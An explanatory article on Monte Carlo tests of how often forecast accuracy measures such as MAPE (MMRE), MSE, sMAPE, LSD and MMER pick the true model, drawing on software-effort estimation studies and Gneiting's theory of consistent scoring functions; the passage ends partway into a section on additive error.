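# Monte Carlo tests of forecast accuracy measures: how often each criterion picks the true model as noise rises

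## Accuracy measures and the test of whether they find the true model

A forecast accuracy measure is a formula that compares a set of forecasts with the actual outcomes and gives a single score. Organisations use these measures to track how good their forecasts are, and forecasters use them to choose the best-scoring of several models that forecast the same quantities. There are many measures, and they often give the best score to different models. A Monte Carlo test, which like all Monte Carlo methods uses computer-generated random numbers, is one way to find out which measures to trust. The researcher specifies a model, generates artificial data from it by adding random error, and uses each measure to compare it with false models. Because the researcher knows which model is true, they can count how often each measure gives it the best score.

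Most of the work on this question comes from business forecasting and software engineering. Businesses and other organisations use the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) more than any other measure, according to surveys cited in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* (Tofallis, 2015). Software engineers, who try to predict how much effort a project will take, call the same formula the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). One can test whether MMRE helps select the best model, which *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) says seems to be its obvious purpose.

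### From errors to a score

A software firm might want to predict effort from function points, a measure of a program's size. The simplest model is a straight line, effort = β₀ + β₁ × function points. As Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (1999) point out in *Assessing Prediction Systems*, the firm could also try different values of β₀ and β₁, a curve, or a machine learning method. It needs a criterion to choose among these options.

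When a single forecast misses, nobody can tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad method, as the textbook chapter *Error measures* notes. Forecasters therefore summarise many errors from the same method. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*. The forecaster fits several models to one part of the data, scores their forecasts on a second part, keeps the best model, and often saves a third part for a final check.

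In the formulas below, yᵢ is the i-th actual value, fᵢ is its forecast, and n is the number of pairs. The common measures are as follows, and a lower score is better for all of them.

- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − yᵢ|
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |fᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ, for positive actuals
- Symmetric MAPE: sMAPE = (1/n) Σ 200 |fᵢ − yᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |fᵢ|)
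- Mean absolute scaled error: MASE = MAE / MAE₀
- Squared log ratio: Σ (ln Qᵢ)², where Qᵢ = fᵢ / yᵢ

The divisor in the scaled error, MAE₀, is the mean absolute error of the naive forecast "same as last period" over the historical data used to fit the model. With T past observations, MAE₀ = (1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|, where the sum runs from t = 2 to T.

MSE and MAE depend on the units of the data. An MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. MSE also gives large errors much more weight because it squares them. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11, so MAE and MSE both equal 1. Changing one of the 10s to a 20 raises the MAE to 1.8 and the MSE to 9.

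MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by the actual value, but this makes it asymmetric. A forecast of 10 for an actual of 8 is an error of 25%, while a forecast of 8 for an actual of 10 is an error of 20%. sMAPE divides by the average of forecast and actual, so the error is 22.2% in both cases. The squared log ratio is also the same in both cases, since ln(10/8) and ln(8/10) differ only in sign.

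Ratio-based measures such as MAPE and the squared log ratio break down when an actual value is zero. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) found infinite or undefined scores on ordinary series, including monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant. They proposed MASE as the remedy. On a single series, MASE always picks the same winner as MAE because the divisor is the same for every candidate. MASE is useful for averaging accuracy over many series of different scales.

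### When the scores disagree

These formulas don't all rank models alike, so the choice among them is more than a matter of taste. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three scenarios of prediction errors for areas of different size, using MAPE and a loss function that takes the size of each area into account. MAPE is 2, 2.5 and 1.97 in the three scenarios, while the loss function is 11.08, 2.9 and 18.19, so the two measures rank the scenarios in exactly opposite order.

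Kitchenham and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in an early simulation. They generated four artificial datasets of 31 points each and fitted each one using three regression techniques. On the dataset with skewed inputs and no outliers, median regression (which minimises the absolute errors) had a lower MMRE than ordinary least squares, 27.8 against 31.0. But least squares had the lower MSE, 2.04 × 10⁷ against 2.25 × 10⁷.

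That is good evidence that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't show which measure is reliable. Kitchenham and colleagues knew the function behind each dataset, but they compared the fitted models only with one another, not with the function itself. Including the function lets us test whether each measure picks the true model.

### The test, step by step

1. Fix a true model, a formula that assigns a true value to every case, and one or more rivals, which are false formulas for the same cases.
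2. Set the noise level σ and draw a data set of n outcomes, each of them a true value disturbed by random error.
3. Score the true model and every rival on those outcomes, with every measure under test.
4. For each measure, record which candidate has the best score. This is the candidate that the measure "picks".
5. Go back to step 2 and draw fresh random errors, until there are R data sets.
6. For each measure, divide the number of data sets in which it picked the true model by R. The result is the measure's recovery rate.
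7. Raise σ and start again.

The noise can be additive or multiplicative. With additive error, the outcome is the true value plus a random amount, and σ is the standard deviation of that amount in the units of the data. With multiplicative error, the outcome is the true value times a random factor, usually e^ε with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Here σ is the standard deviation of ε, the error on the log scale. If σ is 0.5, about two thirds of the outcomes lie between 0.61 and 1.65 times their true value.

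The sample size n is the number of observations in each simulated data set. A firm with records of 30 past projects, for example, wants to know how a measure behaves at n = 30. The number of replications R, which is easily confused with n, is how many data sets the experiment simulates. Increasing R makes the estimate of the true recovery rate more precise but doesn't change the rate itself. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, call the two numbers n_obs and n_sim. They also stress a point that many published simulations neglect, which is that the result is itself an estimate and would differ slightly with another set of random numbers.

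Their tutorial also recommends planning a simulation by specifying its aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities to estimate) or other targets, methods, and performance measures. *Tidy simulation* (2025) uses the same list. Here, the accuracy measures are the methods, the true model is the target, and the recovery rate, which Morris and colleagues call the "correct model rate", is the performance measure. Tests of this kind are uncommon, at least in medical statistics. Of 100 simulation studies that Morris and colleagues sampled from one journal's 2015 volume, 64 were about estimating a quantity and only eight were about selecting a model.

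A recovery rate should be compared with the rate expected from picking a model at random, which is one in two when the true model has one rival and one in five when it has four. A rate well below that level would mean that the measure favours a false model, rather than just being affected by noise.

### One sample by hand

Suppose the true model is the constant 10 and its only rival is the constant 8. If the error is multiplicative and the random factors for n = 3 outcomes are 0.5, 1 and 1.6, the actual values are 5, 10 and 16.

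| Measure | True model (10) | Rival (8) | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 20.33 | 25.67 | true model |
| MAE | 3.67 | 4.33 | true model |
| MAPE | 45.8% | 43.3% | rival |
| sMAPE | 37.6% | 45.0% | true model |
| Squared log ratio | 0.701 | 0.751 | true model |

The true model's errors are 5, 0 and 6, or 100%, 0% and 37.5% of the actual values, so its MAPE is 45.8%. The rival's errors are 3, 2 and 8, or 60%, 20% and 50%, so its MAPE is 43.3%. The rival has the larger error on two of the three outcomes but the lower MAPE, because percentage errors give so much weight to the smallest outcome. In the tally of step 4, this sample counts as a failure for MAPE and a success for the other four measures.

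One sample is weak evidence, however. If the first factor had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, the actual values would have been 7, 10 and 16, and MAPE would have picked the true model too, with 26.8% against 28.1%. Only many samples can show whether a measure tends to pick the wrong model or did so by chance.

For one of the measures in this small contest, the recovery rate follows from algebra, with no simulation at all. The squared log ratio is smaller for 10 than for 8 whenever the average of ln yᵢ lies closer to ln 10 than to ln 8, which means above the midpoint between them, 2.191. If the errors on the log scale are normal, that average is itself normal, with mean ln 10 = 2.303 and standard deviation σ/√n. The recovery rate is therefore

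Φ(0.1116 × √n / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and 0.1116 is the distance from ln 10 to the midpoint. With σ = 0.5 and n = 3 this comes to 65%. Double the noise to σ = 1 and it drops to 58%, not much better than the coin. With n = 30 the two rates are 89% and 73%.

When the noise doubles, the squared log ratio needs four times as many observations to pick the true model equally often. It also needs more observations when the candidates are closer together. A rival of 9 would be less than half as far from 10 on the log scale as the current rival, so the measure would need more than four times as many observations to tell the two apart equally often. These results don't necessarily hold for the other measures, which respond to noise differently.

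### Why the data have to be artificial

The formula above depends on two constant forecasts, normal errors and a convenient measure. With patterned true values, a few more rival forecasts and MAPE as the measure, the algebra becomes awkward or impossible. This is the standard reason for simulating. Morris and colleagues note that an algebraic result may cover many scenarios at once, while a simulation covers only the scenarios that somebody ran but can be used when the algebra is intractable.

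A more basic problem with real data is that nobody knows the true model. In an article on percentage regression, Tofallis calls this the usual situation in finance, economics, psychology and the other social sciences. If MAPE favours one model of a firm's sales and MSE favours another, the forecaster can't check which choice is right. Holding back part of the data doesn't solve this, because scoring forecasts of the held-back part requires choosing an accuracy measure, which was the original question.

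Even if someone knew the true model, they would have only one real history to test it on. The firm has one run of monthly sales, not a thousand runs under the same conditions with different random noise, so R equals 1 and a recovery rate could only be 0% or 100%. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true model and can generate many runs. But the researcher also has to choose the true model, the noise and the competing models, and any of these choices may favour one measure over another. Morris and colleagues raise this concern about comparative simulations in general, asking whether the way the data are generated helps some of the methods being compared and how anyone could check.

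### The true model, the best forecaster and the useful forecast

The recovery rate shows how often an accuracy measure picks the model that generated the data, but people choosing a forecasting model often want to know something else.

Forecasters may want the model that will forecast best, which need not be the true one. In the simplest tests the true model is entered with its exact numbers, as the constant 10 was above. In practice, a forecaster who has the right form of the model still has to estimate its coefficients from limited data, and errors in those estimates make the forecasts less accurate. *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* (2024) includes a simulation with a very weak signal, where R² (the share of the variation that the model explains) is 0.05. At n = 100, the fitted true model has a loss 1.442 times the lowest that any weighting of the candidate models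 could achieve. Two versions of model averaging, which blends several models, do better, at 1.327 and 1.165. At n = 1,000 the true model does best, at 1.069 against 1.142 and 1.330. A criterion that chose either blend over the true model at n = 100 would have failed a recovery test, even though it would have given its user better predictions.

They may instead want better decisions. *Error measures* returns to the demand that alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is right on average and has an MAE of 1. A forecast that follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low has an MAE of 0.5. The chapter does not say which is better, because that depends on how each would affect stocks and shortages. It adds that if logistical constraints lead to the same production plan under either forecast, the two are equally good for the business, whatever their accuracy.

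*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) concludes that a measure of predictive accuracy should preferably fit the application and reflect what is gained or lost by a prediction. Those gains and losses can differ between people in the same firm. Kitchenham and colleagues suggest that the person who estimates a software project may be content to judge the estimate by the ratio of actual to estimated effort. The project manager has more reason to care about the difference between the two, because it determines whether the project makes money, and senior managers care about how the errors add up over a whole portfolio of projects.

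## The true model against one rival: the 2003 study of percentage error

Tron Foss, Erik Stensrud, Barbara Kitchenham and Ingunn Myrtveit ran this kind of test on MAPE and seven other measures in *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE*, which came out as a working paper in 2002 and in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering in 2003. Software researchers were using MAPE, under the name MMRE, to decide which methods predict project effort best, and their studies disagreed. *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, by Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd, later traced the disagreement to the research procedure itself. In the 2003 study, Foss and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether a measure picks the true model over one rival.

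### A true model taken from real projects

The researchers fitted a formula to the Desharnais data, a set of records on 81 software projects, and then treated it as the truth:

ln(effort) = 3.03 + 0.943 × ln(size) + u

Size is in function points and effort in person-hours. Without the error term u, the formula is the same as effort = 20.7 × size^0.943, so effort grows slightly less than proportionally with size. A project of 50 function points should take 828 hours, one of 500 should take 7,260, and one of 1,500 should take 20,460.

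The study multiplies the formula's prediction by a random factor e^u, where u is normal with standard deviation σ = 0.6. If u had mean zero, this factor would average e^(σ²/2) = 1.20, and projects would on average take 20% more effort than the formula predicts. The study instead gives u a mean of −σ²/2 = −0.18, so that the factor has an arithmetic mean of exactly 1. The true model therefore gives the mean effort for projects of each size, which is more than a typical project takes. About 62% of projects take less effort than the formula predicts, and a minority that take much more pull the mean up.

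The researchers simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 30 projects ranging in size from 50 to 1,500. They compared the true model with four rivals, one at a time. Two of the rivals forecast too low and two forecast too high. In each comparison, choosing at random would pick the true model in 500 of the 1,000 data sets on average.

One of the high rivals has an exponent of 0.970 instead of 0.943. This makes its forecasts 11% too high for the smallest projects (920 hours instead of 828) and 22% too high for the largest (24,930 instead of 20,460). On average, they are about 19% too high.

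### The alternatives to MAPE

Four of the other measures matter most below. For project i, yᵢ is the actual effort, fᵢ is the forecast effort and xᵢ is the size.

- Standard deviation: SD = √[Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² / (n − 1)]
- Relative standard deviation: RSD = √[Σ ((yᵢ − fᵢ) / xᵢ)² / (n − 1)]
- Logarithmic standard deviation: LSD = √[Σ (eᵢ + s²/2)² / (n − 1)], where eᵢ = ln yᵢ − ln fᵢ and s² is the estimated variance of the eᵢ
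- Mean magnitude of error relative to the estimate: MMER = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − fᵢ| / fᵢ

SD always picks the same winner as MSE. With multiplicative noise, big projects have much bigger errors than small ones, so a few of them dominate both scores. RSD reduces this problem by dividing each error by the size of the project. Size is the same whichever model makes the forecast, and the forecaster knows it before the project starts.

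LSD works on the log scale, like the squared log ratio, but adds s²/2 to each error. Under this generator, the true model's log errors have mean −σ²/2, which the added term cancels. Without that term, a model that forecast about 16% too low would score better than the true one.

MMER is MAPE with the forecast, instead of the actual value, as the divisor. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy* shows how much this matters, using the example of a project estimated at 1,000 hours. If the project takes 3,000 hours, the error is 67% of the actual value. If it takes 590 hours, the error is 69%. A project that took three times as long as planned therefore scores slightly better on MAPE than one that finished 41% under its estimate. Jørgensen doubts that people in the industry would agree with that ranking. Dividing by the estimate, as MMER does, gives 200% and 41%,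 which reverses it.

### A perfect score against the high rival

MAPE picked the true model over the steeper rival in all 1,000 data sets. RSD picked it 765 times, LSD 746 times and SD 734 times. MMER picked it only 260 times, far fewer than the 500 expected from random choice.

Read on its own, that result would make MAPE the best measure in the contest by a wide margin. But no measure can really be this good at telling the two curves apart with 30 projects and this much noise. Suppose that either curve could be the true one, with equal probability, and that a statistician knew the exact distribution of the errors. The best possible rule would be to pick the curve that makes the data more probable. Its success rate is

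Φ(√(Σ dᵢ²) / 2σ),

where dᵢ = 0.027 × ln xᵢ is the gap between the curves on the log scale for project i. For 30 evenly spaced sizes from 50 to 1,500, √(Σ dᵢ²) is 0.955, and the success rate is 79%. RSD, LSD and SD, at 73% to 77%, are already close to this limit. A measure that gets 100% when the lower curve is true must be doing much worse when the higher curve is true.

A measure that ignored the outcomes and always picked the lower of two forecasts would pick the true model 1,000 times out of 1,000 against any rival that is too high, and never against a rival that is too low. MAPE's perfect score is compatible with this behaviour, so only the contests with the low rivals can show whether MAPE has any skill.

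### The low rivals

MAPE fails against the low rivals. How badly it fails depends on how low they are, and the generator is simple enough for a direct calculation. Consider a model that forecasts k times the true value. Its expected MAPE, as a fraction, is

k e^(σ²) [2Φ((1.5σ² + ln k)/σ) − 1] − [2Φ((0.5σ² + ln k)/σ) − 1].

With σ = 0.6, this gives an expected MAPE of 67% for the true model, where k = 1, and 86% for the steeper rival, where k averages 1.19. The mirror image of that rival, a flatter curve with an exponent of 0.916, forecasts about 16% too low on average. Its expected MAPE is 54%, well below the true model's.

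Luck could still reverse the order in a particular sample. In samples of 30 projects, the gap in MAPE between the true model and either rival has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points. The true model's MAPE is expected to be 19 points lower than the steeper rival's, about four standard deviations, which is why it was lower every time. It is expected to be 13 points higher than the flatter rival's, almost three standard deviations, so MAPE should pick the true model at most about twice in 1,000 samples.

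The same method, with a normal approximation for the difference between two scores, gives rough recovery counts for the other measures. The simulated counts are from Foss and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated.

| Measure | Steeper rival (0.970), simulated | Steeper rival, calculated | Flatter rival (0.916), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 to 2 |
| RSD | 765 | 785 | 745 |
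| LSD | 746 | 770 | 770 |
| SD | 734 | 740 | 700 |
| MMER | 260 | 275 | 955 |

The calculated counts for the steeper rival are all within about 25 of the simulated ones, so the approximation seems good enough for the flatter rival too.

Averaged over the two rivals, MAPE picks the true model about half the time, the same as the imaginary measure that doesn't use the data. MMER has the opposite bias. It nearly always picks the true model over the low rival, but it usually picks the high rival, whose expected MMER of 45% is lower than the true model's 47%. SD, RSD and LSD do about equally well against both rivals. Their many mistakes come from noise, not from a bias toward high or low forecasts.

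The results also show that the choice of rivals can mislead. A researcher who used only high rivals would have concluded that MAPE was nearly infallible and MMER worse than useless, and one who used only low rivals would have concluded the reverse. Foss and colleagues included two of each, which showed that MAPE favors low models and MMER favors high ones.

### "Does not select" or "does not always select"

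The 2002 working paper states its conclusions more strongly than the 2003 journal article. Its abstract says the simulation demonstrates that MMRE "does not select the best model". It calls the consequences dramatic, describes the results of the past 15 to 25 years of research on prediction models as unreliable, and warns that they may have misled the whole discipline. The 2003 version says that MMRE "does not always select the best model" and that the findings "cast some doubt" on studies that relied on it. Both versions advise against using MMRE to compare models and recommend justifying the models theoretically as well as using other measures. Only the later one adds that there is no universal replacement yet.

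The earlier wording is too strong, since MAPE picked the true model every time against the steeper rival. The later wording is correct but so weak that it applies to every measure in the study. SD, for example, missed the true model 266 times against the steeper rival. The important difference is that more data would reduce SD's errors but not MAPE's. If each sample had 120 projects instead of 30, with the same spread of sizes, SD's recovery rate against the steeper rival would rise from about 74% to about 90%. MAPE's rate against the flatter rival, already almost zero, would fall further.

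The claim about 15 to 25 years of research also assumes that the models in those studies differed in how high they forecast. If two models are equally biased and one is more precise, MAPE can still rank them correctly. But there is reason to think that the forecast levels often did differ. Jørgensen points out that least squares regression gives a lot of weight to past projects with unusually high effort, while methods based on analogy may weight all similar projects equally. Regression therefore tends to produce higher forecasts, which would count against it in a comparison scored by MAPE even if its forecasts of mean effort were better. So "some doubt" is fair for any one study, and checking its conclusion would take a new comparison with another measure.

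Many researchers judged an effort model acceptable if its MMRE was at most 0.2 and at least 75% of its estimates fell within 25% of the actual value. Jørgensen checked the work usually cited for these thresholds and found no supporting studies or arguments. When the generator's σ is 0.6, the true model fails both thresholds, with an expected MMRE of 0.67 and only 31% of its forecasts within 25% of the actual value. A firm whose projects followed this generator would have to reject the correct formula if it applied the standard. Multiplying all the formula's forecasts by a constant could lower the expected MMRE only to 0.45, which is still above the threshold.

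### Signs of the problem in 1999

Kitchenham and colleagues had already studied this question four years earlier, in a simulation with four artificial data sets. Two had normally distributed inputs and two had skewed (gamma-distributed) ones. In one of each pair, the researchers also created severe outliers by picking two of the 31 points at random and multiplying their outcomes by ten. They used ordinary least squares, median regression, and robust regression, which gives outliers little or no weight.

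The researchers ran the simulation as a small blind experiment. Lesley Pickard generated the data and computed the scores, and Kitchenham had to identify the data sets and techniques from the scores alone. She identified all three techniques but only two of the four data sets. The techniques were easy to identify because each has a recognizable effect on the scores. Least squares makes the errors add up to zero, and median regression makes the median ratio of actual to estimate equal to 1.

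The first of those signatures shows which techniques forecast too low overall. In the table below, the first number is the MMRE as a ratio, and the percentage is how far the actual total exceeded the forecast total.

| Data set | Median regression | Robust regression | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, with outliers | 35.0 (33%) | 29.3 (35%) | 67.6 (0%) |
| Skewed, no outliers | 27.8 (8%) | 29.9 (1%) | 31.0 (0%) |
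| Normal, with outliers | 1.47 (14%) | 1.48 (20%) | 1.97 (0%) |
| Normal, no outliers | 1.41 (0%) | 1.46 (−2%) | 1.44 (0%) |

In the first three data sets, only least squares gets the total right, and it has the worst MMRE each time. On the skewed data with outliers, robust regression has the best MMRE, but its forecasts add up to about a quarter less than the actual total. On the normal data without outliers, the three techniques have nearly the same totals and nearly the same MMREs.

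This fits a preference for low forecasts, but there is another possible explanation. Median and robust regression give less weight to extreme points and may have a low MMRE because they fit the ordinary points better. The median relative errors support this explanation for the two data sets with outliers, where least squares had the largest, but not for the skewed data without outliers. Least squares had the smallest median relative error on that data, 28% against 33% for median regression, and still had the highest MMRE. The evidence is only suggestive, because there was one sample of each kind and no comparison with the true function.

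The skewed data sets show a second weakness of the measure, which is that a few points determine nearly the whole comparison. The median relative error is 33% but the mean is 2,780%, so a few points must have enormous percentage errors, presumably because their actual values were close to zero.

Kitchenham and colleagues concluded that MMRE measures the spread of the ratio z = forecast/actual and isn't a measure of accuracy at all. They showed that if z is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ_z, the MMRE of a large sample approaches σ_z × √(2/π). This result depends on z having mean 1, but the true model's z averages 1.43 in the 2003 generator, because the actual value is in the denominator and projects with small actual values produce very large ratios. Cutting every forecast by 16% also cuts the spread of z by 16%, so a model can look more stable on this measure just by forecasting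 less.

They preferred to divide by the estimate, because someone with an estimate for a new project wants to know how far the outcome may be from it. The 2003 study calls the resulting measure MMER. The two measures gave sharply different results on data from real projects that Belady and Lehman had collected in 1979.

| Technique | MMRE | MMER |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.42 | 0.65 |
| Robust regression | 0.58 | 0.85 |
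| Median regression | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Least squares is last by MMRE and first by MMER. Because these were real projects, nobody could say in 1999 which measure ranked the models correctly. The counts from 2003 suggest that neither is very reliable here, since MMRE favours low forecasts and MMER favours high ones.

### When percentage error is the right measure

Calling all of these results failures assumes that a good model gives the mean effort, as the true model built by Foss and colleagues does. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022), in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, questioned whether people always want the mean from an estimate. They found that if effort is approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, the estimate with the lowest expected MMRE is the mode, the most likely value. MMRE is then a proper measure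 for estimates of the most likely effort, but not for estimates of the median or the mean. They argue that a log-normal distribution is a reasonable assumption in many software projects, and they illustrate the point with real data.

The 2003 study's generator is log-normal, so the result applies to it directly. For a project of 500 function points, the mean effort is 7,260 hours, the median is 6,070 and the mode is 4,230. A model that forecast the mode for every project would be 42% below the true model and would have a lower MAPE. On this view, MAPE works as a measure of how well a model forecasts the mode, but the simulation used it to look for the model that forecasts the mean.

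Whether this defence of MMRE holds depends on what the estimate is for. A manager who budgets for the most likely effort would see about 73% of projects overrun under this generator, and a large portfolio would cost about 70% more than planned. The mean is more useful for budgets and prices, so the 2003 conclusion holds there. But if a firm asks its developers for the most likely effort and then adds its own reserve, MMRE is a reasonable way to check their estimates.

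Jørgensen found that software professionals use "effort estimate" for planned effort, budgeted effort, the most likely effort and the effort that a project has a 50% chance of not exceeding, often without saying which they mean and sometimes without being aware of it. One project manager who had overestimated by 20% considered that estimate much more accurate than a 20% underestimate on another project, because the manager's team could easily have used up the spare hours and hit the estimate exactly, whereas the other team could not.

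## What each measure aims at, and why the definition of truth decides the winner

The true model in the 2003 study gives the mean effort, but the median and the mode are equally correct descriptions of the same projects. Whether a measure finds "the truth" depends on whether the researcher has defined the truth as the statistic that gets the best score on that measure.

The general theory comes from Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. A forecaster who knows the whole probability distribution of an outcome still has to report a single number. For each measure, some number has the lowest expected score, and that number is the measure's target. If S(f, y) is the score of forecast f when the outcome is y, then T is the target when

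E[S(T, Y)] ≤ E[S(f, Y)] for every forecast f.

If this holds for every distribution in some broad class, Gneiting calls the measure *consistent* for T. MSE is consistent for the mean and MAE for the median. The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so MSE and MAE have the same target. Sales, costs and project effort can't fall below zero but can be very large, so their distributions are usually skewed, and MSE and MAE then have different targets.

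### A forecaster who knows the process and loses

Gneiting shows how far apart they can be with a simulated asset whose daily value is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and a variance, σₜ², that changes from day to day. The asset's long-run average value is 1. Three forecasters predict each day's value. The statistician knows the process and the current σₜ², and forecasts the exact mean, which is σₜ². The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

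These are the average scores over 100,000 days, with the percentage error given as a ratio. The relative error divides by the forecast instead of the outcome, so it is the same measure as MMER.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error (MMER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
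| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician is the true model in this contest but comes first only on squared error. Bad luck can't explain the large gaps, because the test uses 100,000 outcomes. Absolute error favours forecasts of the median, which on a given day is 0.455σₜ². This is less than half of the statistician's forecast, so absolute error penalises the statistician for forecasting too high. Relative error favours a forecast of 2.366σₜ², so it penalises the same forecasts for being too low.

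Percentage error has no proper target here, because values very close to zero are so common that a smaller positive forecast always has a lower expected score. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows both the process and which measure will apply. Under percentage error, Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and gets a score of 1.00, far better than anyone else.

Gneiting concludes that it isn't meaningful to ask for "some" forecast and then score it with "some" measure. Forecasters should know beforehand either the measure or which feature of the distribution to forecast. A recovery test has the same requirement. If the true model forecasts the mean, a measure with a different target can fail to pick that model, however much data is available.

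### Deriving the targets

MAE is lowest when the forecast is the median of the outcomes. Raising the forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step for every outcome below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above, so the total is lowest when half of the outcomes lie on each side.

MAPE divides each absolute error by the outcome y, so the forecast that minimizes its expected value is a weighted median, with weights 1/y. Gneiting proves more generally that multiplying a measure by a weight w(y) gives it the target that the original measure would have if the density were proportional to w(y) times the true density.

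In the hand calculation at the start, the outcomes 5, 10 and 16 have weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0625. The 5 has more than half of the total weight, so the constant forecast with the lowest MAPE is 5, and MAPE picked the rival, 8, over the true 10. When the smallest outcome was 7 instead, its weight was 0.143, just under half of the new total, so the weighted median moved up to 10 and MAPE picked the true model.

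For lognormal outcomes the target has an exact formula. Let u = ln y be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that the median outcome is m = e^μ. The density of u is proportional to exp(−(u − μ)²/2σ²), and the weight 1/y is e^(−u). Their product is

exp(−u − (u − μ)²/2σ²) = constant × exp(−(u − (μ − σ²))²/2σ²).

The weighted distribution is also lognormal, with the same σ but a log-scale mean that is lower by σ². Its median, which is MAPE's target, is m × e^(−σ²). West (2020) notes in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* that this is also the mode of the original distribution. That is why Jørgensen and colleagues could defend MMRE as a measure for estimates of the most likely effort.

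MAPE is biased for other distributions as well as the lognormal. Its target is never above the median and is sometimes much lower, according to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021). That paper also uses a variant of percentage error that allows outcomes of zero. The variant's target is the same as MAPE's or lower, and can often be zero when most of the probability is on zero or small values.

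MMER divides the error by the forecast, so its target is a median weighted by y instead of 1/y. Replacing e^(−u) with e^u in the same algebra gives m × e^(σ²), which is as far above the median on the log scale as MAPE's target is below it.

The squared log ratio is squared error applied to logarithms, so the best forecast under it is exp(E[ln Y]), the geometric mean of Y. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) derives this as one case of a general rule for measures that transform both the forecast and the outcome. Tofallis had earlier proved that a regression model fitted by minimising the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean. For lognormal outcomes, the geometric mean equals the median.

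LSD adds s²/2 to each log error, so its sum of squares is smallest when ln f equals the average of ln yᵢ plus s²/2. In a large sample this is μ + σ²/2, so the target is m × e^(σ²/2), the arithmetic mean of a lognormal variable.

The formula for sMAPE can be rewritten as the average of 200 × tanh(|ln(f/y)|/2) over the cases. Each case's score therefore depends only on how far the forecast is from the outcome on the log scale, and it rises from 0 toward 200 as that distance grows. Lognormal outcomes are symmetric on that scale, and the best forecast is at the centre, which is the median.

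The last column below gives the targets for a median of 10 and σ = 0.4.

| Measure | Target for lognormal outcomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | m × e^(−σ²), the mode | 8.52 |
| MAE, sMAPE, squared log ratio | m, the median and geometric mean | 10 |
| MSE, LSD | m × e^(σ²/2), the arithmetic mean | 10.83 |
| MMER | m × e^(σ²) | 11.74 |

### Five constant forecasts

In Tofallis's trial, the true value is always 10, and the four rival models are the constants 8, 9, 11 and 12. The error is multiplicative with a geometric mean of 1, so the true model predicts the median of the outcomes rather than their arithmetic mean.

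At σ = 0.4, the recovery rates were 52% for the squared log ratio, 39% for sMAPE, 29% for LSD and 11% for MAPE. MAPE and LSD were biased in the directions their targets predict. MAPE, whose target is 8.5, picked a rival that was too low in 88% of samples, while LSD, whose target is 10.8, picked one that was too high in 67%.

MAPE picks the true model less often than the 20% expected from random choice because the true model has only the third-lowest expected score. The expected scores are 31.4% for both 8 and 9, 33.7% for the true model, 38.0% for 11 and 43.9% for 12.

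The squared log ratio and sMAPE both have the right target, but the squared log ratio found the true model much more often because it is more precise. It uses the mean of the log errors, which is the most precise estimate of the centre when those errors are normal. sMAPE flattens out for large errors and behaves more like a median. At this noise level, it needs about 1.7 times as many outcomes to locate the centre equally well.

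More data would therefore help these two measures and harm the others. The reported rates are close to the theoretical rates for samples of about 30 outcomes. The same approximations give the rates for samples ten times as large.

| Measure | Recovery rate in the trial | Calculated rate with 300 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared log ratio | 52% | 97% |
| sMAPE | 39% | 90% |
| LSD | 29% | 9% |
| MAPE | 11% | under 1% |

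A biased measure still favors the true model in expectation if its target is closer to that model than to any rival. With these candidates, LSD does so until σ reaches about 0.31, where its target passes the midpoint between 10 and 11 on the log scale. For MAPE the limit is about 0.23, above which 9 has the lower expected score. Larger samples improve the recovery rate below these limits and reduce it above them.

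The arithmetic mean of these outcomes is 10.83, so 11 is a better forecast of the mean than the "true" 10. A firm that budgets for 100 such outcomes will face an average total of 1,083. The true model gives a budget of 1,000, about 8% too little, and the rival gives 1,100, less than 2% too much. LSD's most common mistake in this trial, choosing 11 over 10, is the right choice for that firm, so it doesn't show that LSD is a poor measure.

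The same issue comes up whenever forecasts of parts have to add up to a forecast of their total. The means of the parts sum to the mean of the total, but medians and modes generally don't sum this way. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* calls using MAPE for such forecasts "inherently nonsensical" and says the same is "potentially" true of MAE and MASE.

### When the error is added

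Tofallis also ran the contest with additive error, and LSD won. The target again explains this result, which may look odd because LSD is built on logarithms and the log scale seems natural only for multiplicative error.

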